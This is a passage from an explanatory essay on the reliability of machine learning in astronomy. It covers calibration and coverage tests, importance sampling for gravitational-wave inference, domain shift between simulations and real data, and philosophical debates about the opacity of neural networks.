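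Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations, but running many did not guarantee that it would disappear. Methods that work on one observation at a time were generally more prone to it. In the sequential ones, an early posterior may wrongly exclude some values, and the method then runs too few simulations there to have much chance of discovering the mistake. These methods are also hard to check. Evaluating one took about 2,800 days of processor time on average, compared with 200 for a method that trains once, and the two astronomical simulators were too slow for these methods to be tested on them.

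Averaging the posteriors of five networks, each trained separately on the same simulations, consistently gave higher coverage than a typical single network. The average is wider where the networks disagree. Some of these ensembles were still overconfident, and training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help. As with the stellar ages that Tayar and colleagues estimated, averaging would not remove an error common to all the networks.

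Another remedy is to relabel the regions. In the example with 870 hits, if the posteriors are bell-shaped, a region labelled 98.9% will contain the truth about 95% of the time, so the astronomer can report it as the 95% region. This correction works on average over the simulations, but it may be too large for some observations and too small for others.

Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, changed the training instead. One technique, balancing, penalises a ratio-estimating network unless its average outputs for genuine pairs and for mismatched pairs add up to one, as an ideal classifier's would. In tests, balanced networks were often either close to calibrated or too cautious. Balancing only works properly with enough simulations. For simulators too slow to provide them, Delaunoy used Bayesian neural networks, which average over many settings of their adjustable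 values instead of relying on one. These too were less overconfident than comparable ordinary networks.

### Coverage tests in galaxy surveys

Cosmologists now publish coverage tests with their results. In *SBi3PCF*, Gebauer, Halder and colleagues (2026) analysed the shapes of about 100 million galaxies from the Dark Energy Survey, which mapped the southern sky from Chile. The gravity of matter along the way slightly distorts the image of each distant galaxy, and the pattern of distortions depends on how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps. The team made 70,000 simulated versions of the survey, trained a network to learn the likelihood, and combined that likelihood with a prior to obtain a posterior.

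Before looking at their results, the team tested the method on 1,250 simulations that they had kept out of training. The test, TARP, checks several parameters at once. It picks a random point in the space of possible values, draws a boundary around it that passes through the true values, and records how much of the posterior lies inside. If the posteriors are correct, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Across eight versions of the analysis, the actual coverage differed from the stated value by at most 0.007, which is less than the 0.028 that corresponds to two standard errors of chance variation. To avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer, the team had multiplied the measured distortions by an unknown factor, which they removed only after the method had passed this and several other tests.

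Another analysis of the same survey, *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 results* (2026), tested coverage on four patches of sky from each of 791 simulated universes. *The joint wavelet ℓ1-norm matches neural compression for tomographic weak-lensing inference* (2026) makes passing such tests a condition for reporting how tightly the data constrain the universe's properties.

Passing a joint test of all the parameters is not enough to show that a model's uncertainties are correct. *Comparing explicit likelihood and likelihood-free simulation-based inference for weak lensing cosmic shear* (2026) found errors in analyses that used an explicit formula for the likelihood, and these errors were much clearer when the test treated each parameter separately. Methods other than neural networks therefore need these tests too.

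### What an average can hide

Coverage is an average over many possible universes or stars, but an astronomer usually wants to know about one. Even when a posterior is exact, its coverage for a particular kind of star can be far from the average. In the earlier example, the training stars had ages of 8 ± 2 billion years and the measurement error was 2 billion years. The 95% region of each star's exact posterior contains the true age for 95% of all stars. That figure falls to 78% for stars that are really 12 billion years old, because the prior pulls their estimates towards 8 billion, and rises above 99% for stars that are really 8 billion years old. If an astronomer studies only the oldest stars, the 95% regions will therefore miss the true age far more often than the stated 5%.

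Alokda, Porciani and Eggemeier (2026), in *Coverage is not enough*, looked for this kind of problem in cosmology. They estimated f_NL, which measures how far the density variations of the early universe departed from a bell-curve distribution. They trained a ratio-estimating network on 800 simulations with f_NL between −300 and 300, and it passed the standard coverage tests. They then ran it on 1,000 simulations with f_NL set to zero and compared its posteriors with those from an explicit likelihood.

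The comparison is most reliable for the power spectrum, which measures how matter clusters on different scales, because the assumptions behind the explicit likelihood hold well there. Across simulations, the two methods agreed closely on the best estimate (rank correlation 0.97) but much less on the size of the error bar (0.48). When the team added the bispectrum, which describes clustering among three points at a time, the network's posteriors were often too wide, and the two measures together could give a weaker constraint than one of them alone. Extra data should not normally make an answer less certain, so the network must have been failing to use some of the information, and the coverage tests had not revealed this.

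Some statisticians try to guarantee at least the stated coverage at every possible true value. *RECAP* (2026) takes this approach and notes that such guarantees can be hard to achieve with many parameters. Bayesian inference has a different aim, and even an exact posterior can fail to meet these guarantees, as the example of the old stars shows.

A model can also have perfect coverage and be useless. If it ignores the spectrum and returns the prior for every star, 8 ± 2 billion years, its 95% regions will still contain the truth 95% of the time. Balancing doesn't prevent this, because a classifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly balanced. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend also measuring how much information the posterior adds to the prior, using the average of log[p(θ|x)/p(θ)] at the true values. This is zero for a model that returns the prior and larger for one that learns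 from the data.

All these tests use simulated data, so they assume that the simulator is right about the sky.

### Checking one answer with importance sampling

Astronomers can check the posterior for each real gravitational-wave event because they have a formula for the likelihood. They subtract a predicted signal from the data and calculate how probable the remainder would be as detector noise. This calculation is easy for one set of masses, spins and positions, but a merger has about 15 such parameters, and conventional programs can take days or even months to search the combinations. A neural network can propose the combinations worth checking.

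Dax, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Importance Sampling for Rapid and Reliable Gravitational-Wave Inference*, combined the formula with a network called DINGO. They drew a large number of samples from the network's posterior and gave each one the weight

w = likelihood × prior / q,

where q is the density that the network assigned to that sample. If the network proposes two combinations equally often but likelihood times prior is three times as high for the first, samples of the first receive three times the weight. This procedure is called importance sampling. With enough samples, the weighted collection follows the posterior given by the formula, even if the network's own posterior was inaccurate.

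The weights also show how good the network's proposal was. If it was perfect, they are all equal. Otherwise a few samples dominate, and the efficiency falls below 1:

efficiency = (sum of weights)² / (n × sum of squared weights).

For four samples with weights 10, 1, 1 and 1, this is 13² / (4 × 103), or 0.41, so the four samples are equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones.

A good network can have an efficiency of only a few per cent. Suppose that the posterior is a bell curve in 15 independent parameters. If the network's error bars are 30% too wide in each parameter, the efficiency will be about 25%, and if they are 50% too wide, about 6%. Error bars that are too narrow lower the efficiency more. If they are 23% too narrow, as in the example with 870 hits, it will be only about 1%, because a few samples far from the centre receive enormous weights. Training penalises a posterior-estimating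 network more for missing parts of the posterior than for excess width, so when its error bars are wrong, they are usually too wide.

Dax and colleagues analysed 42 real black hole mergers using two signal models. The median efficiency was 10.9% with the faster model and 4.4% with the slower one. For GW150914, the first gravitational-wave signal that astronomers detected, it was 28.8%. They drew 100,000 samples per event, so even an efficiency of 4.4% leaves the equivalent of 4,400 independent samples. For another event, GW151012, the network's posterior for the masses clearly differed from that of a conventional program, but the two agreed almost perfectly after reweighting.

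Kofler, Dax and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Gravitational-Wave Parameter Estimation with Transformers*, built a network that still works when a detector is switched off or part of the data is unusable. Its median efficiency was 4.2% on 48 real events, compared with 1.4% for an earlier type of network on the 30 events that it could analyse. In simulations, the median fell from 26.9% with one detector to 3.3% with three, because more detectors make the posterior narrower and harder for a network to match. When neutron stars merge, telescopes must quickly find any flash of light. *Real-time gravitational-wave inference for binary neutron stars using machine learning* (2024) estimates all 17 parameters of such a merger in one second and also uses importance weights.

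A low efficiency can reveal a problem that an average over simulations would miss. When Dax and colleagues ran their method on a burst of detector noise that contained no signal, the efficiency was about 0.001%. They also constructed false data that led a network to give almost the same posterior as for GW150914. The network's efficiency was 0.006% on these data and 1.48% on the real data. Several real events with low efficiencies also had known problems with their data.

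*Accurate and efficient simulation-based inference for massive black-hole binaries with LISA* (Spadaro, Gair and colleagues, 2026) adapts DINGO to LISA, a planned detector in space. The reweighted posteriors passed a calibration test on 1,000 simulated signals, with a median efficiency of about 22%. Yet about ten of those signals had efficiencies below 1%, too few to affect the test. In three further examples, the efficiency fell from 50% for a fairly quiet signal to 12% for a louder one and 0.05% for a very loud one. In the last case, 20,000 samples were equivalent to only 10 independent samples from the posterior, so the reweighted result was mostly statistical noise. The network had still greatly narrowed the search, and a conventional program could start from the region it found.

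A high efficiency is less conclusive than a low one. Suppose a signal could have come from either of two places in the sky with equal probability, but the network samples only one of them. The weights could all be equal and the efficiency 100%, even though the samples miss half of the probability. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) says that the method can correct a network only if the network's samples reach all the relevant values and the effective number of samples is large enough. Drawing more samples helps reveal regions that the network has almost missed, but it can't reveal a region that the network never samples.

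### Why nobody has to follow the network's steps

The likelihood and the prior do not depend on the network. As long as the network proposes samples wherever the posterior has appreciable probability, a worse network slows the calculation, but the calculation still reaches the same posterior. Astronomers can therefore accept the result without knowing how the network's adjustable values (361 million in the version that Spadaro and colleagues trained) produced the proposal.

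Mathematicians can also know that some AI-found proofs are correct without understanding how the system found them. In 2026, AI systems proved several famous conjectures and wrote proofs in a language that lets a program check every step. Importance sampling gives a weaker guarantee because it checks only the points that the network proposes. The likelihood also includes assumptions about the noise in a real detector, which can be false even if the calculation is perfect.

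The formula can also contain a mistake. Before analysing a stretch of data, gravitational-wave astronomers fade its ends to zero to avoid artefacts. This removes some of the noise, and for years the likelihood in several widely used programs included a factor to compensate. Talbot, Biscoveanu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference with finite time series II*, showed that the factor is wrong, because the fading doesn't affect the part of the data that contains the signal, and that including it made the published posteriors too narrow. With the strongest fading used in the detectors' fourth observing run, a bell-shaped posterior would have error bars about 17% too small, and its 95% regions would contain the true value only about 90% of the time.

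The effect was usually smaller. *GWTC-4.0* (2026) reports that the correction increased standard deviations by 7% in one set of tests of general relativity. The team fixed several analyses by reweighting the old samples with the right formula. But reweighting works badly if the old posterior was much too narrow. For GW150914 with the strongest fading, Talbot and colleagues could keep only 0.7% of the samples.

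Importance sampling could not have found this mistake, because it reweights the network's samples to match whatever formula astronomers supply. A coverage test could, and *GWTC-5.0* (2026) reports that such tests confirmed both the error and the correction. However, the error shows up reliably only after several hundred simulated mergers, as Talbot and colleagues found in a test of 5,000, and astronomers typically run fewer than that when they check their software. Importance sampling is still useful alongside coverage tests because it can expose a wrong posterior for a particular event.

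### When there is no formula to check against

The galaxy surveys have no equivalent of this second check. Gebauer and colleagues used simulations because nobody has an exact likelihood for their measurements. Their network learned a likelihood, but using it to check the network's own posterior would be circular. An approximate formula can help, as it did for Alokda and colleagues with the power spectrum. For more complicated measurements, a disagreement between the network and the formula may be the fault of either, and astronomers can't easily tell which.

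Gravitational-wave astronomers may also lose the check as their simulations become more realistic. Spadaro and colleagues point out that data from detectors in space will contain gaps and bursts of noise. Astronomers can add these to the training simulations without writing a likelihood for them, which is one of the main reasons to use simulation-based inference. Importance sampling would still require that likelihood.

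Gebauer and colleagues' coverage test described only an average, so they also ran their five next-best networks on the real survey. The estimate of how much matter the universe contains changed by at most 0.26 of its error bar, and the estimate of how strongly matter clumps by at most 0.16. The result therefore did not depend much on which network they chose, though all six were trained on the same simulations.

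## When the training data differ from the sky

A network can pass a coverage test even if the simulator models the universe inaccurately. Domain shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it later receives, can enter an analysis at several points. An emulator may not quite match the slower simulation it replaces, simulations by different teams give different results, and none matches the real universe exactly.

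### Why emulator errors favour the expected answer

Comparing a survey with simulations takes an enormous number of runs, because cosmologists must try many values of each quantity and many random starting arrangements of matter. According to Hogg and Villar, current experiments could easily use up all the scientific computing capacity of the United States. Cosmologists therefore train emulators. Some predict a simulation's output from its settings, and others add fine detail to a coarse simulation that takes little computing.

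Hogg and Villar imagine two large experiments that both rely on an emulator. Experiment A gets the result everybody expected, while Experiment B gets a very surprising result about neutrino masses that conflicts with other measurements. A slight fault in the emulator could explain B's result, so there is a strong case for spending the computing time to repeat the analysis with the full simulation. Hardly anyone would do the same for A, although a slight fault could also have made an unusual result look ordinary. Hogg and Villar call this a classic example of confirmation bias.

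For example, suppose that astronomers carry out 100 analyses, that 10 of them concern real departures from the standard theory, and that emulator errors reverse 10% of the verdicts in each group. Nine of the real departures will look surprising and one will look ordinary. Of the other 90 analyses, nine will wrongly look surprising and 81 will look ordinary. Astronomers repeat only the 18 surprising analyses with the full simulation, so they remove the nine false discoveries but miss the real departure among the 82 ordinary results.

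| Analyses repeated with the full simulation | False discoveries left | Real departures still missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1 |
| The 18 surprising ones | 0 | 1 |
| 18 chosen at random from all 100 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| The 18 surprising ones and 18 random ordinary ones | 0 | 0.8 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 |

*Average number of errors that remain under each policy in the example.*

Rechecking surprises is a good use of computing time because it leaves one error, whereas the same number of random checks would leave about eight. But every remaining error supports the accepted theory, and later researchers will count the missed departure as one more confirmation. More departures will be missed if the emulator learned mainly from simulations of the standard theory and is less accurate elsewhere. If it reversed half the verdicts on real departures, five of the ten would be missed.

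In a blinded analysis, such as the Dark Energy Survey team's, a team hides its result from itself until it has fixed its method. This would help here only if the team also decided in advance which analyses to repeat, whatever they showed, because everyone can see which results are surprising once the team lifts the blinding. Blinding also does not correct the emulator, which still reverses ten verdicts in the example.

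Random audits follow that rule, but they are a poor way to find one hidden case. Eighteen audits among the 82 ordinary results have a 22% chance of including the missed departure, and astronomers would need 74 audits for a 90% chance. Eighteen audits are also few for estimating how common such cases are, because even if there were 11, the audits would miss all of them about 5% of the time. Astronomers can learn more from the surprises they have already rechecked. If the error rate is the same in both groups and below one half, nine false discoveries and nine real ones among 100 analyses imply a rate of 10% and therefore about one missed departure, although astronomers still wouldn't know which result it was.

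Hogg and Villar also consider the objection that the bias isn't specific to emulators, because full simulations take so much computation that nobody repeats those analyses either. They reply that an emulator greatly reduces the computation needed for the original analysis but not for a check with the full simulation, so the gap between the two grows. The gap matters because faster analyses will be more numerous, and a fixed amount of computing time for checks will cover a smaller share of them. Without this point the reply is not strong, because the check itself takes no more computation than before.

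Their other reply is better. Researchers can find tiny changes to the input that make an emulator give wrong results, which shows that it does not work exactly as its simulation does. Repeating an analysis with its original simulation can only catch slips in the analysis, whereas repeating an emulator's analysis with the full simulation can expose an error that the emulator introduced.

Astronomers could use less computing by running the full simulation only at a few of the values that look most likely under the emulator. This check would be practical for ordinary results too, and a mismatch would show that the emulator is inaccurate at those values. But agreement would not show that the emulator correctly excludes other values, just as importance sampling can't reveal a region that a network never samples. Hogg and Villar also point out that the random starting conditions of a simulated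 universe are too varied for any finite set of tests to cover.

### One galaxy and two simulated universes

With enough computing time, astronomers can correct an emulator's error by running the full simulation, but full simulations also disagree with one another. No computer can follow every star in a large volume of space, so cosmologists write approximate rules, called subgrid physics, for processes too small for the simulation to resolve. The most disputed rules concern feedback, in which exploding stars and growing black holes heat gas and drive it out of galaxies. Nagamine, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *The CAMELS-CROCODILE Simulation Suite*, cite a comparison in which about 10% of ordinary matter in the IllustrisTNG and ASTRID simulations ends up more than 3 million light years from the dark matter it started beside, compared with about 40% in SIMBA.

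CAMELS is a collection of thousands of small simulated universes that cosmologists built for machine learning. In *Cosmology with one galaxy?*, Villaescusa-Navarro, Ding and colleagues (2022) used 2,000 of them, half made with the rules of IllustrisTNG and half with those of SIMBA. Each is a cube about 120 million light years across. They differ in matter density (the share of the universe's energy that is matter), in how strongly matter clumps, and in four settings that control the strength of feedback.

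The team trained networks to estimate these quantities from the properties of a single galaxy, such as its mass in stars, its gas content and the maximum speed of material orbiting in it. They tested the networks on galaxies from 50 universes that were entirely excluded from training. Given 17 properties of one IllustrisTNG galaxy, a network could estimate the matter density to about 10%, but it could not estimate clumpiness. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues suggest that the density can be estimated because galaxies in a universe with more matter hold more dark matter, so material orbits faster in a galaxy with a given mass of stars. Feedback also changes galaxies, but it apparently affects a different combination of properties.

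The team then trained one network on IllustrisTNG galaxies and another on SIMBA galaxies, using the 14 properties that both sets of simulations record, and tested each network on galaxies from the other set. Both networks failed on most of the universes. Neither switching to a model built from decision trees nor using only a few properties helped. When the team plotted the galaxies, both sets showed similar trends with matter density but occupied different regions of the plot. Each network's training set therefore contained few galaxies like those in the other set.

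The training simulations varied two of the feedback settings by a factor of 16 and the other two by a factor of 4. This allowed for astronomers' ignorance about the settings of one set of feedback rules, but not about the rules themselves. The other set of rules produced galaxies outside the range covered by the training simulations. A held-out test drawn from the same simulations could not have shown this.

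An astronomer also could not reach high precision by averaging the estimates for many galaxies. In some test universes, the estimates for all the galaxies were off in the same direction, even when the simulation rules had not changed. As with the stellar ages, averaging does not remove this kind of error. If the errors were independent, averaging over 1,000 galaxies would reduce an error of 10% to 0.3%.

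### Training on several simulations

A simple remedy is to train on both kinds of simulation, IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. *Simulation-based inference from the Lyman-alpha forest 1D power spectrum with CAMELS* (2026) does this for the absorption pattern that hydrogen leaves in the light of distant objects. Networks trained on 475 simulations of each kind recovered the right values without bias. However, the 50 test simulations came from the same two kinds, so the result does not show how the networks would perform on a third, and the paper describes the work as a first step.

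Jo, Genel and colleagues (2025) ran the harder test in *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models TNG, SIMBA, ASTRID, and EAGLE*. Their network compresses a map of hydrogen gas into a set of summary numbers and estimates matter density and clumpiness from them. They trained it on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA and penalized it if the summaries revealed which simulation a map came from, so that it would keep only the information both simulations share.

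The penalty worked as intended. The team scored how well a classifier could use the summaries to tell the two simulations apart, with 1 meaning perfect separation and 0.5 meaning guessing. The score fell from 0.97 to 0.53. The team then tested the network on ASTRID and EAGLE, which had not been used in its training.

| Test simulation | Matter density, ordinary training | Matter density, with penalty | Clumpiness, ordinary training | Clumpiness, with penalty |
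|---|---|---|---|---|
| IllustrisTNG | 4.3% | 4.5% | 4.2% | 7.4% |
| SIMBA | 5.3% | 5.6% | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| ASTRID (unseen) | 14.1% | 10.9% | 20.2% | 10.7% |
| EAGLE (unseen) | 18.3% | 16.3% | 12.9% | 9.2% |

*Relative errors that Jo and colleagues found. The last two rows with the penalty follow from the improvements they report.*

The penalty improved estimates on the unseen simulations but worsened them on the familiar ones, especially for clumpiness, so some of the information it removed must have been useful. Even with the penalty, errors in matter density were about two to three times as large on the unseen simulations as on the familiar ones, and the estimates for EAGLE remained clearly biased.

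The percentage errors make the clumpiness results look better than they are, because the true value ranged only from 0.6 to 1.0. A program that ignored the map and always answered 0.8 would be wrong by about 13% on average. The ordinary network did worse than that on ASTRID and about as well on EAGLE. With the penalty, it did slightly better than the constant guess on both.

As Jo and colleagues increased the strength of the penalty, accuracy on the unseen simulations improved and then got worse. A team could find the best strength by testing many values on ASTRID and EAGLE, but those simulations would then have helped shape the network and could no longer serve as an independent test.

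Nagamine and colleagues doubt that the older simulations are as diverse as they look. IllustrisTNG, SIMBA and ASTRID use different codes, but their rules for feedback are structured similarly, and their makers tuned them to reproduce many of the same observations of nearby galaxies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent simulations. The new CAMELS-CROCODILE simulations set the strength of feedback from conditions in the surrounding gas instead of from properties of the whole galaxy. With standard settings, their galaxy groups form stars up to 2.5 times as efficiently as those in IllustrisTNG.

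The team tested a network that treats a galaxy catalogue as a web of linked points. It had learned from IllustrisTNG simulations with 35 varying parameters, part of a collection described in *Learning the Universe with the 2nd Generation of CAMELS* (2026). On the new simulations, it failed to recover either matter density or clumpiness, and its posteriors were too narrow. Most of these problems came from universes with more galaxies than any in the training set. For universes within the training range of galaxy counts, the error in matter density was only 1.5 times its normal size.

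This result is encouraging in one respect. Anyone can count the galaxies in a catalogue, so a cosmologist can tell when it lies outside the network's training range and decline to use the network on it. Inside that range, there is less warning that the network's errors have grown. If Gaussian errors grew by half while the error bars stayed the same, 95% intervals would contain the true value only about 81% of the time.

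### When the standard theory is a bad teacher

Training on many kinds of simulation takes a lot of computing time, and simulations of unusual physics often take longer to run than those of the standard theory. Cosmologists can reduce the computing time through transfer learning, in which a network first learns from a large set of simulations that are quick to run (pretraining) and then from a small set of slower ones. *Transfer learning for multifidelity simulation-based inference in cosmology* (2025) applies this method to simplified and detailed simulators. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025), in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*, asked whether a network trained on the standard theory could then learn new physics.

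The networks took the power spectrum of matter as input. They were pretrained on as many as 22,000 simulations in which neutrinos have no mass, then trained on much smaller collections that included massive neutrinos, a modified law of gravity or unusual density variations in the early universe. For massive neutrinos, pretraining cut the number of new simulations needed to reach a given total error by almost a factor of ten. It also helped with modified gravity and with one of the two kinds of density variation. Even 2,000 pretraining simulations helped somewhat.

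When the team used a marked power spectrum, which weights each region by its density and is more sensitive to neutrino mass, pretraining made the estimates of neutrino mass and clumpiness worse, most noticeably when there were few neutrino simulations. Massive neutrinos weaken the clustering of matter on small scales, and so does lower clumpiness, but the pretraining simulations included only the effect of clumpiness. An analysis of which scales the network relied on suggested that it had learned to link small-scale changes with clumpiness and then had to unlearn part of that link. Krishnaraj and colleagues call this harmful effect of pretraining negative transfer.

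Pretraining still reduced the total error, because the estimates of the other quantities improved. Anyone judging by total error would have preferred the pretrained network, although it was worse at measuring neutrino mass, the one new quantity. The fault also resembles the emulator problem, in that the network was worse at detecting a departure from the theory it had learned first. The team found the fault only because they knew the true neutrino mass in every test simulation.

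### The gamma rays at the Galactic Centre

NASA's Fermi space telescope receives more gamma rays from around the centre of the Milky Way than astronomers can explain with known sources. The excess might come from dark matter particles annihilating one another, which would be a major discovery, or from a large population of pulsars, spinning remnants of dead stars. These pulsars would be too faint to see individually. Dark matter should give a smooth glow, while pulsars should make the map slightly grainy because several photons will tend to come from the same point. Astronomers can train a network on simulated maps to tell the two apart.

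Most gamma rays from this direction are not part of the excess. Many come from cosmic rays hitting gas between the stars, so a simulated map needs a model of this foreground. If a smooth glow should yield 100 photons per patch of sky on average, chance alone gives the counts a variance of 100. If the real foreground is also 10% brighter than the model in some patches and 10% fainter in others, the mismatch adds 10², or another 100, and doubles the variance. A network trained only on the model's foreground may attribute the extra variance to pulsars, while one trained on a very flexible range of foregrounds may attribute real pulsars to irregular gas.

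*Mind the gap* (2022) concludes that the discrepancy between simulation and reality drives interpretations of the excess. Whether a network attributes the excess to dark matter or pulsars depends partly on the simulations its makers chose. A higher score on simulated maps can't settle which explanation is correct, because two networks can each classify their own simulations correctly and still disagree about the real map.

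Simulation-based inference suits this problem, and *A neural simulation-based inference approach for characterizing the Galactic Center γ-ray excess* (2021) had already applied it. *Applying Simulation-Based Inference to Spectral and Spatial Information from the Galactic Center* (2024) adds the photons' energies to their positions. Energies can help to separate gas from other sources, but a network still has to learn from simulations what energies to expect. Detecting enough of the pulsars individually with radio telescopes would be more decisive, because astronomers could then work out how much of the excess they produce without relying on a network's estimate of a map's graininess.

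### A near-perfect detector of artificial life

Astrobiologists searching for life beyond Earth have labelled examples of life only from Earth. They have trained classifiers on the chemical fragments that samples release when heated, and *Astrobiology in the Time of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes accuracies above 90% in recognising biological material. *Self-assembled versus biological pattern formation in geology* (2026) discusses a classifier trained on only 272 samples that identified signatures compatible with life in rocks 3.33 billion years old. Nobody can test these classifiers on alien life, or on all the lifeless chemistry that other planets can produce, because nobody has the samples.

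Gupta and Adami (2026), in *Can AI Detect Life?*, used a stand-in for life that they could list completely, the self-replicating programs of Avida, a computer world in which small programs copy themselves and evolve. A program of nine instructions, each chosen from 26, can take 5.43 trillion forms, and an earlier exhaustive search had found that exactly 36,171 of them can replicate. Gupta and Adami treated these as living and the rest as lifeless. They trained a neural network on 80% of the replicators and an equal number of randomly chosen non-replicators. On 7,236 held-out programs, half of each kind, it was right 99.97% of the time. Its only mistakes were to classify two non-replicators as replicators.

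They then tried to fool the network. Starting from a random program or one instruction repeated nine times, they changed one instruction at a time and kept each change that raised the network's confidence that the program could replicate. In all 1,560 runs, confidence reached almost 100% within 150 attempts, but none of the resulting programs could replicate. Most were three or four instructions away from the nearest real replicator, which suggests that the network had learned roughly what replicators look like but not what makes them work. Six other kinds of classifier were also easy to fool, though random forests, the kind trained on the 272 rock samples, were slightly harder to fool.

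This experiment shows that confident mistakes are possible, but it does not show how often they would occur on Mars, because lifeless rocks are not adjusted to fool a classifier. Gupta and Adami accept that their result only suggests a weakness in classifiers of real samples, and they propose trying to fool such a classifier with chemical data.

Their figures also show a problem that doesn't depend on a deliberate search. In the held-out test, the network was wrong about 2 of 3,618 random non-replicators, or 0.055%. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 3 billion of the 5.43 trillion possible programs, or some 80,000 for every real replicator. An estimate based on two errors could be several times too high or too low, but false replicators would still vastly outnumber real ones. The classifier could still be almost perfect on the test because half the programs there could replicate,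 compared with about one in 150 million overall.

An astronomer who knew how rare life was could correct the network's confidence for this difference, but nobody knows how rare it is among the samples a space mission will collect. A classifier could help choose which samples deserve more tests, but a high score would be weak evidence that a sample came from a living thing.

### Why labels come from bright, nearby objects

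Astronomers have millions of labels for stars and galaxies, but the labelled objects are not typical. Many of the best labels require a spectrum, and a spectrograph spreads an object's light thinly over thousands of wavelengths. A galaxy twice as far away as an identical one appears a quarter as bright. If the night sky's glow is brighter than the galaxy, a telescope needs 16 times as long to record a spectrum of the same quality, so astronomers could label 16 nearer galaxies in that time.

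Intrinsically bright objects are also overrepresented because telescopes can see them across a larger volume. A star 100 times as luminous as another is visible ten times as far away, in a volume 1,000 times as large. If the two kinds were equally common in space, a list of all the stars above a certain apparent brightness would contain 1,000 times as many of the luminous kind.

Distant galaxies differ from nearby ones in more than brightness. Their light left billions of years ago, when many galaxies were forming stars faster. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues found that a network trained on galaxies from one period failed on those from another, even within the same simulations. A model that works very well on nearby galaxies may therefore do badly on distant ones, for which astronomers have the fewest labels to check its results.

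Astronomers can give more weight to the faint galaxies in a labelled sample, but this can't help if the sample has none. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 labelled galaxies are bright, but 90% of the full catalogue is faint. Each faint labelled galaxy gets a weight of 9 and each bright one a weight of 1/9, so that the labelled sample has the same balance as the catalogue. The efficiency of importance sampling is then about 0.12, which means that the 1,000 labels are only about as useful as 120 chosen at random from the catalogue.

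Weighting also assumes that labelled and unlabelled galaxies of the same brightness and colour are otherwise alike. This may be false. Astronomers can get a distance from a spectrum only if they recognise a feature in it, and at certain distances the clearest features fall outside the spectrograph's range. Galaxies at those distances will then be missing from the training set, even if its brightnesses and colours match the catalogue's.

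### What a check for domain shift can detect

The most direct check is to compare the real observations with the training data. Astronomers can compare galaxy counts and ranges of brightness and colour, or train a classifier to tell real data from simulated data. If the classifier succeeds, the two differ, though the difference may be harmless, such as a noise pattern that does not affect the estimates. Another check is to run the simulator with the inferred values and see whether its output resembles the real observations, preferably including some measurements that the network did not use.

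Researchers can also try to reduce the shift through unsupervised domain adaptation, in which a network receives unlabelled examples of the new data during training and learns to represent the old and new data in similar ways. *Scaling and Cross-Simulation Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for Cosmic-Web Classification* (2026) notes that this can improve the transfer of matter-density estimates between IllustrisTNG and SIMBA. Jo and colleagues distinguish adaptation from their own aim, domain generalisation, in which training uses no data from the new source. Adaptation is attractive for real surveys because astronomers have plenty of unlabelled observations.

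But a network can't use unlabelled data to distinguish a fault to remove from an effect that astronomers want to measure. Suppose again that a feature of starlight measures age, and that the training stars have a mean age of 8 billion years. The readings for a new group of stars average 10 billion. The group may really be 2 billion years older, or it may have the same mean age as the training stars and an unusual chemical composition that makes every reading 2 billion years too high. If the network shifts the new readings down by 2 billion years to match the training set, it erases a real difference in the first case and corrects an error in the second.

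The spread of the readings could also be the same in both cases. The two explanations would then predict the same data, and no test that used only those readings could distinguish them. Any check for domain shift can detect only differences that change the data being checked, so it can't rule out one that changes only what those data mean.

To decide between the two explanations, an astronomer needs information from elsewhere, such as reliable ages for a few stars in the group or a measurement of their chemical composition. Star clusters provided such information for the metallicities estimated from Gaia's coarse spectra and revealed an error that the held-out test had missed.

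The philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to represent. Doboszewski and Elder have a similar worry about black hole imaging. They attribute the problems that machine learning adds more to the simulations that supply the training data than to the opacity of the networks.

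## Opacity and whether a result can be justified without opening the model

Astronomers can carry out all the checks described so far without knowing how a network turns its input into an answer. Some philosophers think this ignorance is a reason to doubt the answer, while others think it does no harm if the checks are good enough. The ignorance is only partial. A network's makers chose its design, have its training data and can print out every number in it, but they can't say what those numbers mean.

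### What makes a process opaque

The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the idea of epistemic opacity in a 2004 book that discusses computer simulations. In many simulations, according to a passage Doboszewski and Elder quote, "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". Simulating a galaxy may take trillions of additions and multiplications, and nobody could check more than a tiny share of them.

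Under Humphreys's broader 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning everything about it that bears on whether to believe the result. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses a stronger form, essential opacity, in which the person could not possibly know them all. A program that its author understands may be opaque to a student until the student learns more, but more study won't help if a process is essentially opaque to human beings.

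Much of the later dispute depends on what "relevant" means. Someone who uses a pocket calculator does not know the state of each transistor, but hardly anyone would doubt the sum for that reason. Whether a network's opacity matters depends on whether it hides steps that a person needs to know before believing the output.

Humphreys often described opaque processes as too fast to follow. Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, replies that speed can't be the problem, because people can examine even a very fast calculation after it has finished. Eamon Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that simulations are open to inspection in the ways that matter, because physicists wrote the equations and mathematicians can show why the method of solving them works. Nobody wrote the rule by which a trained network gets from input to output.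 But some simulations are harder to inspect than this contrast suggests. Creel describes climate models to which programmers have added code simply because the model did not work without it, which makes it hard to say what algorithm the whole program carries out.

### One galaxy classifier, level by level

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rule that turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel also notes that machine learning involves two algorithms, one that guides the training and one that the training produces.

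Another philosopher, Florian Boge, instead separates opacity about how a network learns from opacity about what it has learned, as Doboszewski and Elder explain.

Suppose an astronomer trains a network with 20 million parameters to sort galaxy images into spirals and smooth galaxies, which have no arms. Volunteers provided the training labels.

| Level | What the astronomer can know | What remains unknown |
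|---|---|---|
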